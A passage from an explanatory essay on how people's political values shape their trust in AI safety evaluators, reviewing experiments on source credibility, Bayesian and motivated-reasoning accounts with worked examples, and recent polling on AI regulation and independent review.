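| **Different politics, 80% accurate** | 63, 62 | 24%, 23% |
| **Different politics, 50% accurate** | 56, 58 | 13%, 18% |

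Similar politics raised an adviser's rating by 9 to 13 points, while accuracy raised it by 4 to 7. In both experiments, people rated an adviser who shared their politics but was guessing as more competent than an accurate adviser who disagreed with them politically. This weakens the idea that values affect only trust in motives, since a stranger sorting shapes has no obvious motive to mislead anyone.

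The evidence on whom people consulted is a little weaker. They chose the guessing ally more often than the accurate opponent in both experiments, but the difference was statistically significant only in the first. Accuracy mattered more once people had seen an adviser's answer. When the accurate opponent disagreed with them about a shape, they changed their answer 58% of the time in the first experiment and 52% in the second, compared with 57% and 45% when the guessing ally disagreed.

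Participants also had limited evidence of who was good at the task. They saw each adviser sort only 20 shapes before giving their ratings, so the accurate advisers got about 16 right and the others about 10, a difference that is easy to lose track of while answering political questions. Marks and colleagues kept only people who could say which advisers were politically similar to them, which excluded 37% of those who finished the first stage in one experiment and 46% in the other. The results therefore apply to people who have noticed the source's politics, and many members of the public will never learn that much about an AI evaluator.

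The advisers had no credentials either. Someone who knows that an evaluator employs experienced security researchers may rely less on its politics than someone choosing between two strangers identified by animal pictures.

### Scientists and journals that take political sides

Credentials did not protect the credibility of the scientific journal *Nature* after it endorsed Joe Biden over Donald Trump in the 2020 US presidential election. In *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, Zhang (2023) surveyed 4,260 Americans in summer 2021. Half read a summary of the endorsement, which criticised Trump's handling of the pandemic, and the other half read about the journal's new visual design. Both groups also read that *Nature* was among the most prestigious scientific journals in the world.

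Survey respondents rated separately how far they trusted *Nature* to be informed when giving advice on science-related issues and to be unbiased when giving opinions on contentious ones. These questions roughly measure perceived expertise and perceived independence. Among Trump supporters, learning of the endorsement lowered trust that *Nature* was informed by 0.85 standard deviations and trust that it was unbiased by 0.63. The endorsement therefore reduced *Nature*'s perceived knowledge at least as much as its perceived impartiality, though Trump supporters already had more doubts about its impartiality.

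When the survey offered articles about how well vaccines worked against new COVID variants, 37% of Trump supporters in the control group asked for one from *Nature*. The share was 14 percentage points lower among those who had read about the endorsement. They also trusted American scientists in general less to be informed (by 0.13 standard deviations) and unbiased (by 0.16). Zhang suggests that this wider loss of trust may be specific to very famous journals, which people treat as representative of science.

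An endorsement, however, reflects more than values. *Nature* had also drawn a conclusion about the pandemic that many Trump supporters thought was wrong, so the experiment does not separate a difference in values from disagreement with that conclusion. The effects were two to three times as large among Trump supporters who had thought an endorsement very unlikely as among those who were sure it had happened. This suggests that people were responding to news about the journal, not merely to a reminder of politics. It is unclear how long the effects lasted.

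Biden supporters' trust that *Nature* was informed rose by only 0.11 standard deviations, and their trust that it was unbiased did not clearly change. The Conversation's *When scientific journals take sides during an election* describes another study of journals that endorsed Biden, in which trust in science again fell most among conservatives. As trust fell, people also became less likely to say they would follow scientific advice, such as wearing masks.

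Individual scientists face a similar penalty. In *Politicized scientists*, Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2025) showed 4,000 Americans and 135 journalists invented academic profiles with different political affiliations. According to the University of Bath's *Political posts on X could harm academics' credibility, new study finds*, which describes an experiment with 1,700 people, participants rated the credibility of the academic and of the research from 1 to 10, and said how willing they were to read an opinion piece by the academic. Credibility here covers both competence and trust. Politically neutral scientists were rated the most credible, and stronger political posts reduced credibility more, especially among people who disagreed with them.

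These results don't fit well with the claim that people accept experts only when they share their values. The neutral academics did best overall, though they had not shown that they shared anyone's politics. Hicks and Lobato discuss a possible reason, which is that a scientist who discloses any values may look biased to people who expect science to be free of them. Seeming to hold opposing values may therefore reduce an AI evaluator's credibility much more than seeming to hold shared values would raise it. An evaluator whose politics are unknown could be more credible overall than one that half the country sees as an ally.

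### A language model described as biased

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026, *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*) ran a similar test with an AI as the source. In December 2025 and January 2026, 2,144 Americans each had a short conversation with ChatGPT about an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as the belief that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. The researchers instructed the model, GPT-4.1, to argue for the economists' view without making anything up.

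Before the conversation, a control group saw only a waiting screen. A second group read a general warning that AI systems can be biased. A third read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. A fourth read the same warning as the third, along with true facts about the politics of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and saw a photograph of him with a politician from the opposing party. Republicans read about his donations to Democrats, and Democrats read about the $1 million he gave to Trump's inaugural fund.

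The conversation reduced agreement with the mistaken belief, measured on a scale from 0 to 4, by 1.20 points in the control group, 0.93 in the group that read only about the training data, and 0.86 in the group that also read about Altman. The two political warnings made ChatGPT 23% and 28% less persuasive. The general warning about bias had no detectable effect, so the drop in persuasiveness came from the suggestion that ChatGPT was on the other political side.

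The stronger political warning also lowered people's ratings of ChatGPT's persuasiveness by 0.31 standard deviations and their general trust in AI chatbots by 0.10. The study did not measure how much they thought ChatGPT knew about economics. No group was told that ChatGPT was biased in their favour, so the study tests only the effect of opposing values.

In the transcripts, people who read the stronger warning wrote more and argued more with ChatGPT instead of ignoring it, which suggests how the warning worked. The business owner responded similarly to the AI Security Institute's report, looking for flaws in the test. Someone who distrusts an evaluator's politics may study its report more closely than an ally would, and may sometimes find real mistakes.

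### Comparing the effects

The studies used different scales and measured different things, so only a rough comparison is possible:

| Study | Main outcome | Effect of the source's perceived values |
|---|---|---|
| **Siegrist and colleagues** | Trust and perceived risk | A survey, so no causal estimate |
| **Kahan and colleagues, HPV vaccine** | Persuasion | Gap between groups of 0.83 points in the expected pairing and 0.16 in the reversed one, on a four-point scale |
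| **Marks and colleagues** | Competence | Allies rated 0.5 to 0.7 standard deviations higher |
| **Zhang** | Competence and impartiality | Down 0.85 and 0.63 standard deviations among Trump supporters |
| **Alabrese and colleagues** | Credibility | Larger penalties for stronger political posts |
| **DiGiuseppe and Robison** | Persuasion | Mistaken beliefs 0.22 standard deviations stronger after the conversation, with the stronger warning |

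A source's values seem to affect what people think of the source more than what they think of its subject, partly because beliefs about vaccines or the economy have many other causes. The contrast is clearest in Zhang's experiment, where participants also read a quotation, attributed to *Nature*, that 97% of climate scientists agree humans are causing climate change. Trump supporters who had just lost much of their trust in the journal were about as likely to believe the statement as those who hadn't. But most Americans had probably made up their minds about climate change long before the experiment. Readers of an evaluator's report on a new AI model would be less familiar with the subject and have little other information about it.

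Marks et al. and Zhang both found that opposing values can make a source seem less knowledgeable, not just less honest. The claim about auditors requires this effect, but neither study tested evaluators of AI.

None of these effects is large enough to show that people accept only experts who share their values. Participants rated the accurate adviser with opposing politics 62 or 63 out of 100 for competence. ChatGPT kept almost three-quarters of its persuasive power after the stronger warning. Nearly a quarter of Trump supporters who had just read about the endorsement still asked for the article from *Nature*.

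## Bias or reasonable inference

In many of these experiments, people thought less of a source that contradicted them or had opposing politics. It is often sensible to doubt a source that contradicts you, so this reaction is not necessarily bias. For example, if an outdoor thermometer reads 30°C while snow is falling, the thermometer is probably broken. Researchers disagree about how much distrust of experts comes from this kind of reasoning and how much comes from a wish to side with one's own group.

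### How a surprising report can lower confidence in an evaluator

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability after new evidence. Suppose the union organiser and the small business owner are both 70% sure that an evaluator is competent. Both expect a competent evaluator to be right about a model 90% of the time and an incompetent one 50% of the time. The organiser thinks the model is 80% likely to be dangerous, and the business owner thinks it is 10% likely. The evaluator then reports that the model is dangerous.

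Let *c* be a reader's confidence that the evaluator is competent, *q* the probability of danger the reader had in mind before the report, and *a* the accuracy of a competent evaluator. A competent evaluator may say "dangerous" correctly, about a dangerous model, or mistakenly, about a harmless one. The total chance that a competent evaluator says "dangerous" is therefore

*s* = *aq* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *q*)

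An incompetent evaluator says "dangerous" half the time, whatever the truth. After the report, the reader's confidence in the evaluator should be

*cs* / (*cs* + 0.5(1 − *c*))

For the organiser, *s* is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, so his confidence becomes 0.518 / (0.518 + 0.15), or 78%. For the business owner, *s* is 0.18, so her confidence becomes 0.126 / (0.126 + 0.15), or 46%.

| | Organiser | Business owner |
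|---|---|---|
| **Confidence in the evaluator before the report** | 70% | 70% |
| **Confidence after "dangerous"** | 78% | 46% |
| **Confidence after "not dangerous"** | 55% | 79% |
| **Belief in danger before the report** | 80% | 10% |
| **Belief in danger after "dangerous"** | 93% | 28% |

The two readers started with the same opinion of the evaluator and applied the same rule to the same report, so they could end up 32 points apart without either wanting to reach a particular conclusion. If the report had concluded "not dangerous", the business owner would have had more confidence in the evaluator than the other reader did. The 2011 study found the same reversal when it varied the conclusions attributed to the authors whom participants were judging.

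The business owner now doubts the evaluator, but the report has almost tripled her estimate of the danger. Someone can reasonably think less of a source and still move towards its conclusion. She would be making a mistake if she first lowered her confidence in the evaluator to 46% and then used that figure to weigh the same report. She would be counting her surprise twice, and her estimate of the danger would be only 19%.

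A surprising report damages an evaluator's credibility more when people expect experts to be highly accurate. If competent evaluators were right 99% of the time, the same report would reduce the business owner's confidence to 34%, because a competent evaluator would so rarely make what looks to her like a mistake. An evaluator who advertises near-perfect accuracy may therefore lose more credibility by reporting something people find hard to believe.

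### The motivated account

The main rival explanation is that people process information in ways that protect their standing in a group whose values they share, usually without realising it. Kahan (2016), in *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1*, argues that this can be rational for the individual. One citizen's belief about climate change has almost no effect on the climate, but it can affect how that citizen gets on with friends and colleagues. Likewise, the business owner's opinion of the AI Security Institute won't make AI safer, though it might affect how other members treat her at a meeting of her trade association.

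Many experiments have found the kind of pattern this account predicts. Ditto et al. (2018), in *At Least Bias is Bipartisan*, combined studies of partisan bias and found an average effect of r = 0.245, with nearly the same effect for liberals (0.235) and conservatives (0.255). This modest effect supports the view that both sides judge information more favourably when it suits them. However, people with different starting beliefs could produce a similar pattern by following Bayes' rule.

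Kahan's reply to the Bayesian account starts from another way of writing the same rule:

prior odds × likelihood ratio = posterior odds

The likelihood ratio measures how much more consistent the evidence is with one hypothesis than with the alternative. In the worked example, a report of "dangerous" is about 3.5 times as likely if the model is dangerous as if it isn't, and both readers use that ratio. Kahan points out that Bayes' rule describes what to do with a likelihood ratio but not where to get one. A person could choose a ratio that fits their group's beliefs and still do the arithmetic correctly.

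In his account, values affect both parts of the calculation. The business owner might think danger only 10% likely because people like her tend to think so, and she might also give an unwelcome report a weight of 1, which means ignoring it. In Kahan's interpretation of the 2011 experiment, each author's view was evidence about what experts believe, but participants gave it weight only when it suited their group.

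Kahan distinguishes this from confirmation bias, in which people weigh new evidence by whether it fits what they already believe. The two are easy to confuse because someone's existing beliefs usually fit their group's. To tell them apart, researchers can change what the evidence means for the group without changing the person's beliefs about the facts.

In one experiment of this kind, Kahan and others told some participants about geoengineering, technology that might limit warming without restricting commerce. Participants who favoured free markets then rated evidence of climate change as stronger. Those suspicious of markets found the evidence less convincing than similar people who had read about the need for stricter emission limits. Different prior beliefs about the climate don't explain this on their own. But participants may have drawn conclusions about the source, since a scientist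 who talks about geoengineering may seem less like a campaigner against industry.

Kahan also cites experiments on nanotechnology, which most participants knew little about. Information about it divided people along cultural lines even though they had no earlier position to defend. In another study, participants watched a film of a protest. The researchers told some of them that the protesters opposed abortion and told others that the protesters supported gay rights. People with different worldviews disagreed about whether the protesters had blocked and screamed at pedestrians, and their views reversed when the cause changed. These cases are useful for AI because most readers of an evaluator's report will not have a firm opinion about the particular model. But people can have general expectations about new technologies or how certain protesters behave, and a Bayesian would expect those to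 affect their judgments too.

### Why the accounts are hard to tell apart

Kahan himself shows with an invented example that growing disagreement doesn't prove anyone is biased. Three Democrats and three Republicans read a study suggesting that humans are causing climate change, and all six agree that its evidence should triple the odds that this is true. Daphne, a Democrat, raises her estimate of the probability from 33% to 60% and so changes her mind. Rita, a Republican, raises hers from 1% to 3% and still doesn't believe it. The other two Republicans had already taken the study into account, so they have no reason to change their estimates. A pollster would find that more Democrats now believed in human-caused warming and no more Republicans did, although everyone had treated the evidence fairly.

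Druckman and McGrath (2019) discuss the wider problem of "observational equivalence". People who want to be accurate but trust different sources can behave just like people defending their side, so an experimenter who sees only the behaviour can't tell which process produced it.

Random assignment doesn't automatically separate bias from reasonable inference. In *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) criticise two common designs. In "outcome switching", researchers keep the description of a study's methods the same but vary whether its conclusion is welcome to the participant. In "party cues", they attribute the same information to either a political ally or an opponent. Either change affects more than a person's motives, because people usually also have reason to think an unwelcome conclusion is false, and they usually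 think an opponent has been wrong before.

The 2011 experiment used outcome switching, so it shows that the conclusion affected whom people saw as an expert, but not that a wish to protect their group caused the effect. The HPV vaccine experiment has a similar problem, because an advocate's book list could change what participants expected him to know or leave out.

*People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* (Hedrih, 2025) describes three experiments in which people's prior beliefs affected their judgments of political arguments more than the quality of the arguments did. This result is just as hard to interpret, because some people may have been defending their side, while others may have had good reason to suspect an argument for a conclusion they thought false.

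### Tests with a clearer standard

One solution is to give people information whose reliability is known, so that Bayes' rule gives a correct answer. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Bayesian or biased?*, asked 501 Americans how likely they thought 16 political statements were to be true, half favouring Democrats and half Republicans. After each one, participants saw "TRUE" or "FALSE", which they knew was right two-thirds of the time. Later they judged the statements again. Someone who had thought a statement 60% likely and then saw "TRUE" should have raised their estimate to 75%.

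In a second experiment, 1,004 participants weren't told the exact accuracy of the messages and had to estimate it. They changed their beliefs less than Bayes' rule required, but neither experiment found much sign that participants consistently favoured their own party. People who did better on a test of reflective thinking came closer to the right answer. This was a problem for the motivated account, because earlier studies had found that the most reflective people were the most divided, and some researchers had concluded that people use their reasoning skills to defend their side.

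The experiments have limits that matter for evaluators. Tappin and colleagues avoided entrenched disputes such as gun control, where they thought bias might be more likely. The second experiment also calculated the right answer from each participant's own estimate of the messages' accuracy. If people had misjudged a source's accuracy for political reasons, the calculation would have treated that misjudgment as correct, yet the judgment of the source is the main thing in dispute with AI auditors.

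Tappin and colleagues also give a reason not to rely only on people's ratings of a source. In a 1987 study by the psychologist Ziva Kunda, women who drank a lot of coffee were more critical than others of research linking heavy coffee drinking to a disease in women. Yet they became considerably more worried about getting the disease. The business owner in the worked example does much the same. A survey with questions only about the evaluator's competence would not measure the change in her view of the model.

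An experiment by Thaler, described in Little and Nunnari (2025), *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, more directly tests how people judge a source. Participants gave a number they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. A source of unknown reliability then told them the true answer was higher or lower. Since they considered both equally likely, neither message should have changed their opinion of the source, as the formula above shows when *q* is 50%. But people still tended to trust messages that would move their beliefs in the direction they wanted. This is good evidence that motives can affect how credible a source seems, at least when the source has no track record.

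Other recent work suggests that people's motives and prior beliefs both matter. *Of preferences and priors* reports four studies, with 4,010 participants, that compared people who judged politically relevant research blind with people who did not. Political preferences and prior beliefs independently biased the ratings. *Is Information or Motivation to Blame for Partisan Beliefs?*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a study in which differences in the facts people had encountered could not fully explain their partisan beliefs.

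Little and Nunnari's experiments suggest when motives matter most. They use the fact that, under Bayes' rule, the order in which people receive information should not affect their final belief. But if people want their party to be right, learning its position first could affect how they interpret everything that follows.

In the first experiment, participants read about real American ballot propositions and saw which party's politicians supported them, either before or after seeing reasons for or against. An endorsement from their own party had more than twice as much influence as a reason in favour. Participants also found reasons that matched the endorsement more persuasive. But the order made no detectable difference, so people may simply have treated their party's support as useful information.

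In the second experiment, the researchers removed the party endorsements and assigned people at random to argue for or against a proposition. When participants learned their side only after reading the information, those arguing in favour were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for it than those arguing against. When they learned their side beforehand, the difference was nearly 12%. The need to argue seems to have affected how they used the information.

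If this result applies to AI evaluators, motivated reasoning may be more common among lobbyists, campaigners and politicians who argue about an evaluation than among people who read about it in the news. Little and Nunnari make a similar suggestion about political elites in general, but they call it speculative. The experiments in *Evidence can change partisan minds but less so in hostile contexts* are broadly consistent with this suggestion. They concerned the Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance law, and people of both parties responded to evidence, but less so in hostile contexts.

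People may also rely less on political cues when they have other information. *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information* (Tappin and Mckay, 2026) reports two large experiments in which information about a policy weakened the influence of party cues, but getting people to think harder did not. This suggests that readers might pay less attention to an evaluator's politics after learning what the evaluator tested, if they can understand the details.

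### When shared values are relevant evidence

The Bayesian account explains why a reader might doubt an evaluator who contradicts them, but it is less obvious why the reader should care about the evaluator's values. *Climate Change and Cultural Cognition*, a philosophy paper, asks whether trusting only experts who share our worldview is irrational or "an inescapable part of rational belief management". The answer depends on what the evaluator is asked to decide.

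Evaluators make many choices that technical skill can't settle, such as which harms to test for and how much risk is acceptable. An evaluator worried about biological weapons may never test whether a model helps employers monitor their staff, which the organiser might care about more. He has reason to ask whether the evaluator shares his priorities, because the answer affects how useful the report is to him.

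Values also affect how sure someone should be before issuing a warning. Let *F* be the harm from a false alarm and *M* the harm from missing a real danger. An evaluator who wants to minimize expected harm should warn when the probability of danger is above *F* / (*F* + *M*). If missing a danger is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 10%. If the two are equally bad, it is 50%. Two equally skilled evaluators with these different thresholds could agree that a model is 30% likely to be dangerous, but only the first would warn about it.

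The business owner should therefore interpret a warning differently depending on who gives it. Suppose a cautious evaluator warns about 95% of dangerous models and 40% of harmless ones, while an evaluator who dislikes regulation warns about 60% of dangerous models and 5% of harmless ones. If she initially thinks a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, a warning from the cautious evaluator should raise her estimate to 21%, and a warning from the other should raise it to 57%. She has good reason to give more weight to a warning from someone who shares her dislike of regulation.

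The same reasoning could explain part of the HPV vaccine result, in which the gap between the groups nearly disappeared when advocates argued against the position people expected of them. Participants may have thought an advocate would take an unexpected position only if the evidence was strong. So a larger response to an ally's unwelcome conclusion isn't proof of bias.

Purely factual findings are different. The business owner's views on regulation have no bearing on whether the AI Security Institute correctly counted how often GPT-6.2 Astra broke into its simulated network. To doubt the number because of the institute's values, she would need a reason to think its staff had lied, miscounted or left out other runs. She could more reasonably ask whether their values had influenced the decision to test the model without active defenders. The National Cyber Security Centre's view that the result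 requires a response is even further from pure fact, because it depends partly on how much risk a country should accept.

Even where values are relevant, they mostly affect what an evaluator looks for and when it gives a warning, and are a much weaker reason to doubt its skill. Participants' preference for political allies in the shape-sorting experiment by Marks and colleagues is hard to defend on these grounds, because politics had no bearing on whether a shape was a "blap". One could argue that participants thought their allies had shown good political judgment and reasonably expected it to carry over to shapes, but they had also seen how well each adviser sorted them.

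### More reports and a known track record

The accounts make clearer predictions when readers receive more evidence. Suppose several evaluators test the same model independently and all report that it is dangerous. Each is as likely to be competent as the evaluator in the worked example. Under Bayes' rule, the readers should respond as follows:

| Evaluators reporting "dangerous" | Business owner's belief in danger | Her confidence in the first evaluator | Organiser's belief in danger | His confidence in the first evaluator |
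|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 70% | 80% | 70% |
| 1 | 28% | 46% | 93% | 78% |
| 2 | 58% | 60% | 98% | 80% |
| 3 | 83% | 73% | 99% | 80% |

The business owner doubts the first evaluator until others agree with it. By the third report, she is slightly more confident in that evaluator than she was at the start, because danger no longer seems unlikely to her.

Kahan predicts that people with opposing outlooks won't converge, however much valid evidence they receive, unless something changes what the belief means for their group. If the business owner gives every unwelcome report a weight of 1, she will still think danger is 10% likely after the third. A weaker form of motivated reasoning would be harder to detect, because if she gave each report some weight, but too little, she would still be persuaded eventually, but more slowly.

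A failure to converge wouldn't prove Kahan right either, because the table assumes that the evaluators work independently. If the business owner thinks they all copied the same test, she learns nothing new from the later reports and should stay at 28%. The climate experiments described earlier fit the Bayesian account somewhat better, since people who heard about a scientific consensus mostly moved towards it. But their other beliefs changed only slightly, so motives may also have played a part.

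A track record tests the evaluator more directly than a series of unverified reports does. Suppose the evaluator from the worked example assesses five other models, and everyone later learns that it was right each time. A competent evaluator is 1.8 times as likely as an incompetent one to get each answer right (0.9 / 0.5), so each success should multiply the odds that this one is competent by 1.8. The business owner's confidence would rise from 46% to 94% and the organiser's from 78% to 98%, which would close most of the gap between them. On a strong version of the motivated account, the business owner would instead find reasons to dismiss the successes, for example by calling them luck.

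*Facts Over Partisanship* (2025) tested how people respond to feedback about a source's accuracy. Participants were initially biased towards their own party's sources but learned to trust reliable sources from either party. They learned roughly as well whether the information was political or neutral, and paying them for accuracy made no difference. This is evidence against the claim that people accept only sources that share their values. It also suggests that the preference for political allies in the shape-sorting experiment might have faded with clearer feedback.

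People learned less well, however, when they were less sure how reliable the sources were. That is a serious limitation for AI evaluators, because the public rarely finds out whether a warning was right. If a developer fixes a dangerous model before anyone misuses it, the business owner may remember the warning as a false alarm.

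## Whom the public trusts to judge AI safety

People who roughly agree about how dangerous a model is have little reason to differ in how much they trust the evaluator who reports on it. In the worked example, the organiser and the business owner reacted differently to the same report because he thought the model 80% likely to be dangerous and she thought it 10% likely. If he had started at 75% and she at 55%, with everything else unchanged, a report of "dangerous" would have left his confidence in the evaluator at 77% and hers at 72%.

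A mismatch in position can therefore divide the public over AI evaluators only if people with different values already disagree about AI danger. A mismatch in values can divide the public even without that disagreement. In the shape-sorting experiment by Marks and colleagues, people rated political allies as more competent at a task unrelated to politics. Public agreement about AI would help an evaluator whose politics nobody knows, but might not help one with a well-known political reputation.

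### Worldviews and attitudes to AI

For *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (2023), O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues surveyed 3,524 American adults in May 2021 about AI in general and about six uses of it, including medical diagnosis, predictive policing and autonomous weapons. They measured respondents' individualism and egalitarianism, using questions adapted from Kahan's, as well as their general dislike of risk and scepticism about technology.

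These four measures predicted attitudes quite well. The researchers' statistical model explained 8% of the variation in support for government regulation of AI without them and 20% with them. But some of the improvement probably has little to do with worldviews, because one of the items on scepticism was "I am worried about where all this technology is leading", which is close to asking people what they think of AI.

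Individualists saw more benefit in AI, as they tend to with new technologies, but so did egalitarians, who are usually more wary. The researchers suggest that people may expect automated systems to weaken hierarchies that egalitarians think unfair. Conservatives were more hesitant than liberals about using AI but less willing to let the government regulate it. On climate change, by contrast, the people who see the most danger usually also want the most regulation, so the two sides are easy to identify. In 2021 there were no such sides on AI, so an individualist like the business owner could not have used her values to work out which view she was expected to hold.

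However, the survey predates the release of ChatGPT and included no questions about dangerous capabilities. Someone's opinion of AI in hospitals is weak evidence of whether they would believe that a model can break into a company's network.

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues also surveyed 425 master's students who had just taken a graduate course in AI, most of whom had worked in technical jobs. On standardised scales, the students were about half a point less individualistic than the public and a quarter of a point more egalitarian. They were also further to the left. Only 12% worked directly in AI, so they are only a rough guide to an evaluator's staff. But if evaluators hire similar people, the business owner will often be right to guess that the testers don't share her values.

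### How far AI divides Americans

Polls rarely measure worldviews, so the best recent evidence compares political parties. In late September 2026, AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research centre NORC, surveyed 2,140 American adults (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). It found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. An Economist/YouGov poll about four months earlier found a much smaller difference between the parties, with 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans saying that AI was advancing too quickly (YouGov, 2026).

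The gap between the parties may have grown over the summer. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) note in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that President Trump has opposed slowing AI development, and some Republicans may have followed him. But the two pollsters used different samples and slightly different questions, which could also explain the change. In both polls, a majority of each party was worried about the pace of AI development.

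People can think AI is moving too fast without thinking it is dangerous in the way evaluators test for. For example, a truck driver in Minnesota told Ortutay and Sanders that his main concern was losing his job. In a Politico poll with a more direct question about danger, 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity (Goddard, 2026, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*). They were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind other countries to reduce that risk, and Trump's voters were especially likely to prioritise staying ahead.

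A Fox News poll in December 2025 asked registered voters to choose between developing AI carefully and advancing rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten chose the careful approach, as did majorities in every group, although Democrats and liberals were more likely to choose it than Republicans and conservatives (Balara, 2025).

Americans therefore seem to disagree less about whether AI is dangerous than about what to give up to make it safer. An evaluator who reports that a model can help make a biological weapon would contradict few people's beliefs, but would be taking a side by adding that the developer should delay the model, while Chinese developers carry on.

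Climate change has divided Americans much more than AI has. In the survey by Kahan and colleagues, the two main worldview groups were about 60 points apart on whether most experts agreed that temperatures were rising, and their majorities were on opposite sides. The largest party gap on the pace of AI is 22 points, with both majorities on the same side. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because Kahan's team compared people with clearly opposed worldviews, whereas each party contains a mix of worldviews. A survey that sorted people by worldview might find a larger gap on AI.

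AI is also more divisive where it overlaps with older disputes. In the AP-NORC survey, similar shares of Democrats and Republicans wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control, protecting workers and promoting innovation. They differed more on minimising environmental harm and competing with other countries. An evaluator who measures a data centre's pollution might therefore face the kind of partisan reaction that climate scientists face, even if an evaluator who tests for cyberattacks doesn't.

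Some researchers think opinion on AI is already dividing along party lines. PsyPost's *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* describes a study in which people's views of AI and of what the government should do about it corresponded to their existing political preferences. A national survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that AI itself was not a polarised issue, much as in 2022, but that the parties differed in how much they trusted scientists to keep the public's interests in mind. The second finding may matter more for evaluators, because two people who are equally worried about AI can still disagree about the motives of the people who test it.

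An AI company's reputation can become politically divided within two years. In the Axios Harris Poll 100, which rates the most visible brands in America, OpenAI scored one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, and 12 points higher in 2026 (Washington Times, 2026). Nvidia, Meta and X also became relatively more popular with Republicans. Public disputes with politicians don't always make an organisation's reputation partisan, however. Anthropic had a gap of only one point in 2026, its first year in the poll, even though the Trump administration had ordered federal agencies to stop using its products earlier that year. Most evaluators are much less famous than these companies, which may protect them from becoming politically divisive.

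### Support for independent review

In June 2026, during a dispute between Anthropic and the US government over the safety of a new model, the polling company Verasight asked 1,690 American adults how strongly they supported or opposed several rules for AI. One rule would require independent third parties to review the most powerful systems before deployment. According to Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), 53% strongly supported this rule and another 36% supported it. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) reports support of 91% among Democrats and 87% among Republicans. Public disclosure of safety tests was about as popular with both parties.

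This is good evidence that support for an outside check on AI companies is not partisan. It is weaker evidence that people prefer independent evaluators to other judges, because the question included no others. In the same survey, about 80% also supported letting the federal government block the release of a risky system. Another survey found strong support in both parties for a federal AI agency and for tests designed by the government (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Survey shows bipartisan support for federal AI safety regulations*). People who are worried about AI may support almost any kind of oversight.

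Fathom's *AI Governance* reports a survey in which Americans trusted independent experts and nonprofits most to ensure that AI has guardrails, ahead of technology companies, federal agencies and elected officials. Fathom is a nonprofit, funded by philanthropists, that advocates independent verification of AI. The result therefore supports both its policy and organisations like itself, which is a reason to check it against other research. Brundage and colleagues, who also favour third-party auditing, cite polling in which Americans preferred evaluation by independent experts to self-assessment by companies and, less strongly, to direct testing by the government. But in research on who should certify AI in marketing and social media, consumers approved most of government certifiers, followed by nonprofits and then for-profit companies. Whether people prefer government or independent overseers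 seems to depend on the question asked.

Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, surveyed 2,000 American adults in March and April 2025 about which institutions they would trust with advanced AI (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle 2026, *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*). Respondents rated how important it is for a responsible entity to monitor and oversee the most capable systems. On a ten-point scale, 48% gave the highest rating and 78% gave at least a six. The researchers then asked whom respondents would trust most to "manage and operate" these systems. The options were the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, no oversight, and none of the above.

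"None of the above" was the most common answer. More than half of the people who chose another option picked one of the two partnerships. The researchers treat "none of the above" as having no opinion, which may be right for many people. But the options didn't include a university, an auditing firm or a nonprofit, even though the earlier question had mentioned a nonprofit as an example of a responsible entity. Someone who wanted METR or a team of academics to do the job might also have answered "none of the above."

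The question also covered operating AI, which is different from judging it. Someone might trust a public-private partnership to run a powerful model and still want an outsider to test it.

RAND's analysis didn't include party or worldview, but it related people's choices to their other attitudes. Each extra point people gave to the importance of monitoring multiplied their odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "none of the above" by about 1.23. Each extra point of concern about Chinese leadership in AI multiplied the odds of choosing the US government by about 1.14. People worried about China also leaned towards private firms. Americans could therefore care about the nationality of whoever judges AI as well as the judge's views on markets or equality, and neither of Kahan's scales measures concern about nationality.

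Support for international oversight may also be less firm than it looks. In Fathom's survey, support for international coordination on artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) fell sharply when the question made clear that the United States would give up some control.

### A seven-country experiment on regulation

Americans might be unusual, as they were in the research on climate scientists. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the US in December 2025. In their conjoint experiment, people saw pairs of options whose features varied at random and chose the one they preferred from each pair. Comparing choices across many pairs lets researchers estimate how much each feature matters.

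People chose between proposals for regulating AI in workplaces, policing or warfare. Each proposal prioritised either safety or innovation, relied on either governments or technology companies, and was either national or international. People chose proposals that prioritised safety 12 percentage points more often than those that prioritised innovation. They also preferred governments to companies and international regulation to national, but these effects were about a quarter as large.

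Left-right ideology made no difference to people's preferences about the design of AI regulation. Neither ideology nor trust in government predicted general support for regulating AI, but how risky people thought AI was and how much they knew about it did. These findings, which come from more than one country, are some of the strongest evidence that AI has not yet become a left-right issue.

Preferences varied more by country than by ideology. Respondents in China, Germany, the UK and the US preferred giving authority to governments rather than companies, while Brazilians slightly preferred companies, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. Americans had no clear preference between national and international regulation. People with high incomes, a good education and professional or managerial jobs put less weight on safety relative to innovation than others did, but more strongly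 preferred governments to companies. The people most likely to read an evaluator's report may therefore have somewhat different priorities from the general public.

The experiment didn't vary who tests the models. It also referred to governments in general, and people may feel differently about their own government.

### Trust in an actual government

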